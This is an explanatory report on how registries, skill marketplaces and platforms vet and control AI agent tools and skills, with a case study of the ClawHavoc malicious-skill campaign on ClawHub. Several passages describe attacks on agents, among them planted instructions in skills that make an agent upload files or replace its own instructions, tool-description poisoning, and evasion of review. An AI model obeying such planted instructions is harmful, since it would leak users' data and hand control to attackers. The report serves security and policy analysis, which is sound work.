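# Registries, Marketplaces and Platforms as Gatekeepers for AI Agents and Their Tools

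## Who stands between an AI agent and the tools it uses?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software or on the web for someone, beyond producing text. The language model at its centre only generates text, so the actions depend on tools and add-ons that link the model to a mailbox, a database or a browser. Strangers write many of these, and users find them in online catalogues. At the other end, shops, payment networks and other online services decide whether an agent may come in and act at all. Any of these organisations can be a gatekeeper, meaning an intermediary able to prevent harm by refusing, limiting or withdrawing access. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same word more narrowly, for very large platforms that the European Commission has designated.)

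### Tools, servers and skills

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or querying a database. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard and runs either on the user's machine or remotely. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a schema that defines the tool's inputs, and usually a plain-language description.

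The agent runs in an agent application, such as Claude, ChatGPT or a coding assistant, and the application connects to the servers. The Model Context Protocol's architecture page calls this application the "host" and makes it responsible for controlling connections and enforcing consent.

A skill is a different kind of add-on. The Agent Skills standard, which Anthropic also started, defines it as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. A tool does one thing when the agent calls it, while a skill explains how to do a whole job, including which tools to call. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes a tool as verifiable before use, because its schema can be inspected, and a skill as only partly verifiable.

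A publisher is the person or organisation that submits a tool, skill or agent for distribution. A registry is a catalogue of these that records who published each one and where to get it. A marketplace is a service where users find and install them, and public skill marketplaces are also called hubs. The distinction between registry and marketplace is not always clear in practice, since a marketplace may take its entries from a registry and add search and ratings.

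### An invoice skill, from publication to first action

In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) describes a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails, extracts totals and saves attachments to a shared drive. Someone on the team then installs an add-on advertised to reconcile invoices automatically. Suppose the add-on is a skill by a developer nobody at the firm knows.

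The developer writes the folder and puts it in a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub is already an intermediary, because it can take a repository down. Kraishan (2026) ran into a copyright block of this kind while fetching the code of more than 14,000 MCP servers from GitHub for *Same Name, Different Server*.

Next the skill needs a listing, and how it gets one depends on the marketplace. On ClawHub, the hub for the agent software OpenClaw, the publisher submits the skill. ClawHub then runs three detectors on it (software that checks whether a tool or skill is malicious) and can flag the skill or restrict its visibility. On SkillsMP, the developer doesn't have to submit anything. An early version of SkillsMP's page describes a scraper that gathers skills from public GitHub repositories and leaves out those with fewer than two stars. The page also tells users to review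 the code themselves. SkillsMP could refuse to index the invoice skill, but it may have had no dealings with the person who wrote it. SkillsMP also does not run a security scanner, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

A bookkeeper at the firm now searches for "reconcile invoices". The marketplace decides which skills appear and in what order, so it could rank a questionable skill lower or hide it.

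At installation, the agent application and the employer may also be able to stop a skill. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the bookkeeper copies the skill's folder into a directory on the computer, so there is no upload for anyone to inspect. In the claude.ai web application, the bookkeeper uploads a zip file. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation describes a content scan for such uploads, available to customers on its Enterprise plan, which the application could use to flag a problem. The employer could forbid all outside skills, but the same documentation notes that administrators cannot centrally manage custom skills on claude.ai, so a small firm would have to rely on its staff to follow the rule.

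A skill loads in stages. When the agent starts, the application puts the skill's name and description in the model's prompt, which takes about 100 tokens (a token is a short chunk of a word). The rest stays on disk. When the bookkeeper asks the agent to deal with this week's supplier bills, the model matches the request to the description and reads the full instructions. If those call for a script, the agent runs it and receives only its output, so the model has not read the program it runs unless it opened the file for some other reason. The application is the only intermediary at this point, and it could decline to load the skill or ask the bookkeeper first.

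The instructions begin with a search of the mailbox. The application has already asked an MCP server for its list of tools. The model picks an email tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the call, and the result comes back to the model. Three parties could block the call. The application could show it to the bookkeeper and wait for approval. The MCP server could reject a request that goes beyond the permissions the firm granted, and so could the email provider, for instance by letting the agent read messages but not send them. GitHub and the marketplace have no part in this exchange.

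In Bouzoukas's scenario, all seems well for a week. Then a supplier calls because the automation has forwarded a confidential attachment that should have stayed internal. The supplier is a third party, meaning someone affected by an agent they neither installed nor agreed to deal with.

### Why the phone-app comparison only goes so far

Bouzoukas calls an add-on marketplace "an app store for actions". The comparison holds until the add-on is installed, then weakens in three ways.

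Skills also differ from phone apps in the language they are written in. An app store's scanners examine code, but a skill can do harm through instructions in plain English. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheet files, whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill's folder needs no malicious program because the agent does the uploading. To catch this, a reviewer has to judge whether the upload makes sense for a skill that summarises spreadsheets.

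Skills also differ from phone apps in what they can access. A phone's operating system keeps apps apart and makes each one ask to use the camera or contacts. A skill can generally use whatever the agent already has access to. Kraishan says the same of locally installed MCP servers, whose code runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system. How much this matters depends on the application. On Anthropic's API, skills run in a sealed container without network access, whereas in Claude Code they have the same network access as any other program on the computer. A script that tries to send a firm's invoices to a stranger would therefore fail on the API but could succeed in Claude Code. This makes skills more like ordinary desktop software than phone apps, and Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software and to use only trusted sources.

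The last difference, that the model rather than the user picks the skill or tool, also has no good precedent in desktop software, where people open apps themselves. The Model Context Protocol's specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe how an application should arrange this. The model chooses largely by the tool's description, which the publisher writes. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail, under names such as "send_gmail_message" and "gmail_send". If a user has connected two of them, the model may choose between them based on a description the user has never seen.

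### Five kinds of intermediary

Open catalogues aim to record whatever is publicly available. The main example is the official MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched in September 2025 as a "primary source of truth" for others to build on. It stores self-reported information about servers but not their code, which is hosted elsewhere. Its maintainers can remove spam, malicious code and impersonators, but the project expects downstream marketplaces and companies to apply stricter criteria.

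Public skill marketplaces, such as ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh, serve end users directly. They differ a good deal in how much they check the skills they list. *Inside the Skill Market*, a July 2026 comparison, found that ClawHub's evaluation centres on security while SkillsMP offers no evaluation data. ClawHub's checks did not stop attackers from distributing hundreds of malicious skills there in a campaign that came to light in February 2026.

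Some AI companies run their own directories, usually alongside an agent application. GitHub (2025), which makes the coding assistant Copilot, opened its MCP directory with a curated selection of servers. Anthropic publishes ready-made skills for common document formats. These collections can be far smaller than the open ones. Tang and colleagues counted 199 entries in the marketplace of Cline, a coding agent, and 137,327 on the Chinese site mcpmarket.cn.

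Registries inside an organisation serve its own staff and agents. The City and County of San Francisco hosts an MCP registry on its government domain. Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace*, a feature for teams that keep online services running, lets one team share skills with others. It ties each installation to a specific version of the code, so later changes arrive only if someone updates it or has turned on automatic updates. Internal registries can also list agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as a managed company directory that combines agents' identities with rules on what they may access.

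Finally, platforms and payment networks do not distribute add-ons, but they can stop an agent from buying anything by refusing it access. Payment networks and large retailers already offer shopping research tools and agent modes, as The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* reports, while Lawfare describes Amazon blocking ChatGPT and other AI tools. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that platforms have long had access rules for independent apps and merchants, but an agent inside a customer's account does not necessarily come as either. A platform may have good reasons to restrict such an agent, including fraud, privacy and the load on its systems, but it may also simply not want another company's agent between itself and its customers. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about who decides whether an agent gets access. An analysis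 in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology describes two possible outcomes, one in which platforms keep the authority to define who may act and another in which an agent with its user's explicit authorisation could count as an extension of that user.

### Admission, permissioning and revocation

Gatekeepers have three powers. Admission is deciding whether to let a tool, skill or agent into a catalogue, a company's computers or a shop's website. Vetting, or checking a publisher, tool or agent, usually comes before admission but can also happen after listing. Permissioning is deciding which data an agent or tool may reach and which actions it may take. Revocation is withdrawing a listing, credential or permission so that the tool or agent stops working.

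Few intermediaries hold all three in full.

| Intermediary | Admission | Permissioning | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open catalogue | Accepts or rejects an entry | None | Removes the entry |
| Public skill marketplace | Lists, flags or rejects a skill | None once the user has a copy | Removes the listing |
| AI company's directory | Chooses what to list | Considerable, if the company also makes the agent application | Removes the listing; may also block the add-on in its own application |
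| Registry inside an organisation | Chooses what staff may install | Decides who gets access, if tied to the organisation's access controls | Withdraws access for staff and agents |
| Platform or payment network | Lets an agent in or blocks it | Allows some actions and refuses others | Blocks the agent, account or payment |

The invoice skill shows why the right-hand column should be read carefully. If the marketplace deletes its listing, new customers can no longer find the skill there, but the agent keeps using the folder on the bookkeeper's computer. To stop this, someone has to remove the folder, or the application or the email provider has to cut off the agent's access. The marketplace saw the skill before anyone installed it but has the least control over what it does afterwards. The email provider can block the agent but may never learn that a skill prompted the request.

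### How much there is to check

Yang and colleagues report that SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files, and they crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub. *Agent Skills* (2026) found 40,285 skills on skills.sh on 5 February 2026. Growth has been very fast. The early version of SkillsMP's page mentioned above showed a count of 17,570. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which sampled SkillsMP and ClawHub, cites crawls that found 15,082 listings on one of the two in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Its sample also suggests that there are fewer publishers to vet than skills, since publishers averaged 4.1 listings each on SkillsMP and 1.7 on ClawHub.

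The best overall count of MCP servers comes from Tang and colleagues, who collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces. These listings covered 124,267 distinct projects, from which they extracted about 1.3 million tools. The official MCP Registry is much smaller. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026, and Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135.

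These totals overstate what a user could run. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the registry's servers that install as packages on the user's machine, and tried to connect to each. Of these, 48.8% answered properly, 37.5% never started, and 13.3% failed for lack of credentials.

The duplication matters more for gatekeeping than the dead entries do. There are about three listings for every project, so a server that one marketplace removes may well remain available on another. Users can also usually replace a refused tool, because Tang and colleagues found at least one functional alternative for 98.5% of tools. But nearly a quarter of the 58,915 capabilities they identified are specialised and depend on a single tool.

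## What harm has come through open marketplaces?

The best-documented harm came through ClawHub in early 2026. OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, runs on the user's computer, and people connect it to their email, calendars and chat accounts. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill for it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### The ClawHavoc campaign

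*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Four days later, seven attackers published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

The security company Koi made the campaign public on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent, and had personally checked each finding. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of the skills were malicious and 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign.

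The skills posed as tools that OpenClaw users were likely to search for. The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools such as wallet trackers. Another 57 posed as YouTube video summarisers or downloaders, 28 as software updaters, and 17 as tools for connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. A further 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's own installation program, apparently to catch people who mistyped it.

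Their documentation looked professional, but its first step was to install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows it was a program that records keystrokes. Outside the main campaign, two skills did their advertised job while also giving an attacker control of the computer, and a supposed weather tool stole the file containing the agent's credentials.

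In the main campaign, the user installed the malware and the agent was hardly involved. Antiy suggests that technically skilled people fell for this because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working. Some attackers also targeted the agent. In *Technical Report*, a survey that the security company Snyk carried out in the same week, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection, text meant to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

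By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824. The new total included some skills unrelated to ClawHavoc, and a few of the new ones posed as security scanners. ClawHub had almost quadrupled in size, to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to under 8%. Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, more than Koi because it included packages no longer on ClawHub. Twelve accounts had published all 1,184, and two of those accounts had published 90% of them.

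### ClawHub's response

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report a skill, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. Maintainers also removed malicious skills by hand. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that later that month ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub would block any skill flagged as malicious and rescan the others daily. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in plain language match no known virus.

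The first clean-up missed some malicious skills. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their results on 5 February, 8 of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available to install. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that ClawHub removed on 3 February, while a variant with almost the same name stayed up and gathered nearly 100 installations. The scanning also missed some. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. OpenClaw then banned the accounts involved. Five is a small number compared with the hundreds from early February, but it includes only the skills that one team found.

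Attackers have also used other marketplaces. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (May 2026) counts 969 malicious skills across ClawHub and skills.sh. JFrog sells security software, so it has some incentive to report large numbers, but it says it filtered out many false positives. Older software registries contain far more malicious code in absolute terms. JFrog found 171,592 malicious packages in 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

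In June, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service described a separate attack on OpenClaw users. A skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked both developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps, according to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A malicious skill is one whose author means to harm the user. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit or that could cause damage by accident, and its author may have meant no harm.

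Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a skill that was vulnerable whether or not anyone exploited it. The skill told agents to check Moltbook's website every few hours and replace their instructions with any new version they found. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this would let whoever ran the site take over the agents of its 1.5 million users. More commonly, skills are vulnerable because they read web pages or forum posts, where an attacker could plant instructions for the agent. Snyk's scan found this exposure in 17.7% of ClawHub skills, many of which need to read outside content to do their job.

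The largest survey of vulnerabilities is *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 the researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and skills.rest. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose code had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their scanner then looked for 14 patterns, ranging from serious ones, such as hidden instructions or credential theft, to mundane ones, such as failing to specify which version of an outside program to use.

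The scanner found at least one vulnerability pattern in 26.1% of the skills. The most common were ways of sending data to an outside party (13.3%) and of gaining more access than the skill's purpose required (11.8%). Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability as skills with only instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested the scanner against skills they had labelled by hand. About 87% of its flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false alarms and the misses roughly cancel out and the true share is about 27%. So 26.1% may well be a good estimate of what they set out to measure, which is much broader than malware. They say their method cannot reliably separate malicious skills from carelessly written ones. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because they legitimately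 do what an attacker would do.

Even the study's "high severity" figure, 5.2%, can include skills that are not malicious. Liu and colleagues say high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but their definition also includes patterns that merely create an immediate risk. They also fixed the severity of each pattern in advance, so nobody judged the intent behind each skill.

### How many confirmed cases hold up?

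The lowest published share of malicious skills is 0.16%, from a follow-up study of 98,380 skills from public registries. Ou and colleagues report that the study confirmed 157 as malicious based on their behaviour.

Yang and colleagues later rechecked those 157 skills because they needed reliable examples for testing detectors. For each skill, they asked whether its author intended to compromise the user and whether it could do damage. They confirmed only 95 as malicious and classed 34 as benign. The other 28 either had a legitimate purpose but could do harm, or contained something suspicious but the author's intent was unclear.

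The disagreement over those 28 may be only about definitions, since a skill can behave dangerously without its author meaning any harm. The disagreement over the 34 is harder to explain that way, because Yang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in them. If only 95 skills were malicious, the malicious share in the original study drops to just under 0.1%.

Yang and colleagues also reviewed a second collection, which listed 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces. Removing duplicates left 193 distinct skills, and they confirmed 148 of these as malicious. Attackers often publish the same skill many times, so a count of listings can be several times higher than a count of distinct skills. The number of listings matters to someone searching a marketplace, who may run into any of the copies, but someone building a detector learns little from seeing the same skill again.

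### Why the published percentages differ so much

| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up study described by Ou and colleagues | 98,380 from public registries | Confirmed malicious from behaviour | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub by 3 February 2026 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces, December 2025 | High-severity pattern | 5.2% |
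| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Critical-level flag from a scanner | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 83,473 on ClawHub | High-risk flag from Tencent's detector | 28.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84,560 on ClawHub | High-risk flag from NVIDIA's detector | 50.4% |

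Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. The last two rows cover almost the same skills on the same marketplace, so the gap between 28.0% and 50.4% comes largely from the detectors. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure, with over 90% of the most popular skills in a sample from ClawHub failing its audit. The audit's first stage blocks a skill if it fails any one of several checks, which is reasonable for a cautious auditor but makes the failure rate a poor measure of how many skills are malicious.

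Counts of confirmed cases, by contrast, can be too low. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, so the 76 they confirmed as malicious are a minimum. This helps explain why they confirmed 1.9% of ClawHub's skills as malicious, while Koi reported 11.9% in the same week.

Scan results also depend on which skills are scanned. Snyk's scanner gave critical-level flags to none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh and to 13.4% of all skills ever published on ClawHub. Because the first figure covers only popular skills, the gap may not reflect a difference between the marketplaces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the two registries are difficult to compare without a full scan of skills.sh.

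Removed skills also distort the numbers. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they first collected, because the code was no longer online. They note that malicious skills are especially likely to disappear this way, so their high-severity figure could be too low.

Finally, a percentage can be wrong if it relies on an outdated total for a fast-growing marketplace. Ou and colleagues repeat Cisco's estimate that ClawHavoc's 800 or more malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, but Koi's own figures for mid-February give less than 8%. Cisco may have used an earlier, smaller total. Snyk counted 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February, and 824 is about 21% of that number.

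Koi's 11.9% is probably the best estimate of the chance that a skill picked at random from ClawHub at the start of February 2026 was malicious, since it covers every skill then on offer and a person checked each finding. For other marketplaces or quieter months, the larger study's 0.16% is a better estimate, though it could exclude malicious skills that nobody managed to confirm.

### Malicious MCP servers

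There is less evidence about MCP servers. The first malicious one that researchers reported in real use was postmark-mcp, in September 2025. Its publisher copied a server for sending email through the Postmark service and distributed the copy on npm. It worked normally until an update made it secretly send the publisher a copy of every email.

Surveys of MCP servers have mostly looked for weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite early work that found 7.2% of servers vulnerable and 5.5% affected by tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. Guo and colleagues cite a study that compared descriptions with code across 10,240 servers and found that about 13% could perform high-risk operations their descriptions did not mention. The omissions could be due to deception or poor documentation. These percentages do not measure how many servers are confirmed to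 be malicious, so they cannot show whether MCP servers are safer than skills.

### What is known about victims

A malicious skill does harm only when someone uses it, and there is little evidence about use. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account still online in early February, with 14,285 downloads between them. In a campaign on skills.sh, attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

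Despite that headline, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people can inflate download counts, which an attacker might do to make a skill look popular. Researchers and automated scanners also download skills. In the skills.sh campaign, some people may have downloaded a skill before it contained anything harmful. In ClawHavoc, users who downloaded the skill also had to follow its instructions and install the malware before it could harm them.

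Koi lists what Atomic Stealer can steal, but not what it stole or from whom. Some people very probably did lose passwords or money, since the malware worked and one attacker's server was still responding when Koi tested it, but any particular number would be a guess. ClawHub can't directly see what happens after a download, and the malware runs separately from the agent. Someone who finds their cryptocurrency wallet empty a few weeks later may never connect it with a skill they installed for summarising YouTube videos.

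## What do registries check before they list a tool?

Most registries check that publishers control the names they publish under and that each listing is in the right format. Some also scan the contents for malicious code or instructions. A few AI companies review every submission before they list it.

| | Who may publish | Checks | When | Assurance to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or a domain | Software checks the name, the format and the link to the package, but not the code | Before listing | None |
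| ClawHub | Anyone with an account in good standing | Scanners look for malicious content and unexplained powers | Before listing | Audits are a strong signal but no guarantee |
| skills.sh | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | An AI model and three security companies' scanners examine the skill | After the first installation | Best efforts, no guarantee |
| SkillsMP | Anyone; a scraper gathers public skills | At least two GitHub stars (in an early version of the site), no security scan | Before listing | None; users should review the code |
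| Anthropic's directories | Developers whose submission Anthropic accepts | Anthropic reviews safety, security and compatibility | Before and after listing | Review against a published policy |
| ChatGPT's directory | Publishers who have verified their identity | OpenAI scans the submission, then reviews it | Before listing, with automated checks on later server changes | Review against published guidelines |
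| GitHub's MCP directory | Publishers in the official MCP Registry who ask to join | GitHub chooses | Before listing | A curated selection |

### Getting into the official MCP Registry

Suppose a developer called Alice has written an MCP server that reports the weather. To list it in the official registry, she must give it a name that starts with an identifier she controls. If she uses her GitHub account, the name would be io.github.alice/weather-server. If she owns the domain example.com, she can start the name with com.example instead.

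GitHub is the simpler route. Alice runs the registry's publishing program, follows a link to GitHub and enters a code. The registry then lets her publish under her own username. To publish under an organisation's name, she has to be one of its owners on GitHub. According to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation, ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could publish servers in the organisation's name or overwrite existing ones.

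To prove control of a domain, Alice needs a pair of cryptographic keys. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. She can put it in the domain's DNS records, which mainly tell other computers where to find the domain, or in a file at a fixed address on her website, which the registry fetches over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. When she logs in, her computer signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry uses the public key to check the signature. A stranger who copied the public key could not produce the signature without the private key.

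Alice then submits a file called server.json, which contains the server's name and description, where to find it and how to start it. The registry's software limits the length of the free-text fields, partly to keep out spam. According to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, the registry also checks that the publisher owns the package and limits which package registries an entry may point to. For servers distributed through Docker, which packages software in ready-to-run containers, GitHub explains that the publisher adds a label to the package containing the server's registry name. Alice can't add this label to someone else's package, so she can't attach her listing to it.

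Once the file passes these checks, the server is in the registry. Nobody has to read the code, or even the description, first.

### What the MCP Registry removes, and what it leaves to others

Maintainers can remove a server after it is listed, but the Model Context Protocol project's moderation policy limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Illegal content includes copyright violations and hacking tools. The ban on malware applies whatever the author intended, so a security researcher can't list a malicious server as a demonstration. Maintainers don't remove servers for bugs, security vulnerabilities, adult content or duplicating other servers' functions, so a weather server with a flaw that lets attackers read the user's files could stay listed.

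The maintainers do not fully enforce even this short list. The policy lists non-functioning servers among those to remove, yet more than a third of the servers in Afsar's sample never started. The project tells anyone who uses its data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and its terms of use disclaim any guarantee of accuracy or safety (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry is still officially a preview more than a year after its launch, and Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* of April 2026 gives no target date for a finished version.

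According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's overview of its registry, the maintainers rely on package registries and marketplaces to scan code. Package registries such as npm host the code and run their own security checks, and marketplaces that copy entries from the MCP registry can add further checks.

Under this arrangement, a remote server can reach users without anyone having examined it. The server runs on its publisher's own machines, and its listing may contain only a web address, leaving no package for npm or anyone else to scan. Marketplaces may add checks, but the registry does not require them to. Even when there is a package, scans can miss malicious code, as with postmark-mcp, which reached users through npm.

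### What proof of identity shows

If a server's name starts with com.example, whoever published it controlled example.com at the time. This check makes it hard for a stranger to pose as the company that owns the domain or to publish a false update to the company's server. It also gives the registry's maintainers an account or domain to act against if the server turns out to be harmful.

Proof of control does not show that the publisher is honest or competent. Anyone can open a GitHub account or register a domain, including one that closely resembles a well-known company's. A thief who takes over an account can prove control of it as easily as the owner. ClawHub required a GitHub account, but that did not keep out the ClawHavoc attackers.

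OpenAI is stricter and requires publishers to verify their identity, for the name that the ChatGPT directory will show, before they submit anything. This probably makes it harder for a banned publisher to come back under a new name, which on GitHub takes only a new account. But a verified publisher can still publish a badly secured tool.

Proof of control also fails if the registry doesn't apply it to every listing. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes a case involving ClawHub's plugins, which are packaged extensions for OpenClaw. Some plugin names start with the name of an owner, as in @openclaw/security-gate. In June 2026 the company Manifold Security found 23 plugins with names starting @openclaw or @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code. Manifold checked each by hand and found nothing malicious, but a user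 would have had good reason to think OpenClaw had made them.

ClawHub's documentation already said the name had to match the owner. However, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, ClawHub had not reserved the official names for every package already published. HEAL Security reports that ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins by 19 June and had added a process for disputing names. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* procedure, claimants can offer evidence such as control of a domain, a GitHub project's history or a trademark, and staff then decide.

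ClawHub also stops publishers from using topic labels to endorse their own skills. Publishers can choose their own topics, but ClawHub rejects "verified", "official", "audited" and similar words.

### ClawHub's checks before listing

ClawHub now holds back every new release until automated checks have finished, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide. ClawHub first confirms that the person may publish for the chosen owner, then validates the name, version, files and other details. It stores the release as "pending" and scans that exact version. Users can't find, install or download the release until the scan is complete. If the scanners find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish it.

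OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page says the main test is whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. Many useful skills need passwords or the ability to run commands, so ClawHub doesn't treat requests for these as malicious in themselves. For example, it would make sense for an invoice skill to read a mailbox, but not to also forward attachments to an unexplained address.

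Two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, check ClawHub's skills, and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, weighs their findings along with each skill's contents. A skill can be listed despite a bad result from an outside scanner. Yang and colleagues collected skills listed on ClawHub, and SkillSpector recommended against installing up to 45.8% of those it had analysed.

A listing alone therefore doesn't show that a tool is safe. ClawHub labels a skill "Pass" only if it finds no visible issue above low risk. It also lists skills labelled "Review", which may be legitimate but deserve a closer look, and skills labelled "Warn", in which it found a serious concern.

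ClawHub sometimes uses its admission rules to make up for a scanner's weakness. Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, cannot inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it until Tencent fixes the problem.

Besides malware, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* rules ban fake invoices, covert monitoring and software for generating fake engagement. They also ban installation commands that download and run a program without giving users a clear way to review it. That rule would cover the kind of installation step used in ClawHavoc. Publishers may not flood ClawHub with near-identical skills, though it accepts large catalogues if the skills differ and people use them.

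### Marketplaces that scan late or not at all

The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, which lists a skill once someone installs it from a public GitHub repository using Vercel's installation program. Developers don't submit skills to the site. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls it "a leaderboard, not a registry".

The first installation also triggers the first review, so the first person to install a new skill gets it unreviewed. Anthropic's Claude model then reads the skill's text files, and reads them again if a later installation shows that they have changed. Vercel asks Claude to look for things that would stop a user from understanding what the skill will do, such as scrambled code or an unexplained command that downloads and runs a program. It doesn't ask Claude to flag forceful instructions or access to credentials, because it regards skills as "prompt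 injections by design". Claude immediately flagged a malicious skill that Vercel wrote as a test, but this one success is weak evidence of how well the system detects real attacks.

Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, also audit the skills. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that a skill flagged as malicious disappears from the rankings and search results, but people who go directly to its page can still install it after seeing a warning. Vercel removes a skill from the directory only if it fails all three audits, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*.

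Other marketplaces check less. Yang and colleagues report that skills.rest, like SkillsMP, has no scanner. The web-software project TanStack runs a registry that searches npm for packages with a particular keyword and lists any skills inside them. Developers don't need to submit anything, according to TanStack's *Get Listed on the Registry*.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. This is still true of SkillsMP and skills.sh, but it is no longer true of ClawHub unless only human review counts.

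### Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub choose what to list

Anthropic's Software Directory Policy covers the MCP servers, skills and plugins it lists for Claude users. Several of its rules concern tool descriptions, which Claude uses to choose tools. Developers must describe narrowly what each tool does and when to use it, and the description must match the tool's actual behavior. They may not write descriptions that make Claude use a tool unnecessarily, or interfere with Claude's use of other tools.

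The policy also bans hidden or encoded instructions, which a reviewer could easily miss. Software may not tell Claude to fetch instructions on how to behave from an outside source, because a reviewer can't assess instructions that are written later. Moltbook's self-updating skill would break this rule.

Developers have to do a fair amount of work to get listed. They provide:

- a test account with sample data, so that Anthropic can try out every function
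- at least three working examples
- documentation, verified contact details and a way for users to get support
- a privacy policy, if the software collects user data or connects to a remote service

They must also confirm that they own or control any web address the software connects to. Anthropic refuses some kinds of software, such as tools that transfer money, unless it has given written permission.

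A test account lets a reviewer see what the software does, which a scan of its text can't fully show. But a dishonest publisher could program a remote server to recognise the account and behave well during the review. Anthropic also reviews software after listing it. Under its 2025 directory terms, it has no obligation to list a server and may remove one. The policy applies only to Anthropic's own directories, so a Claude user can still install a skill from elsewhere.

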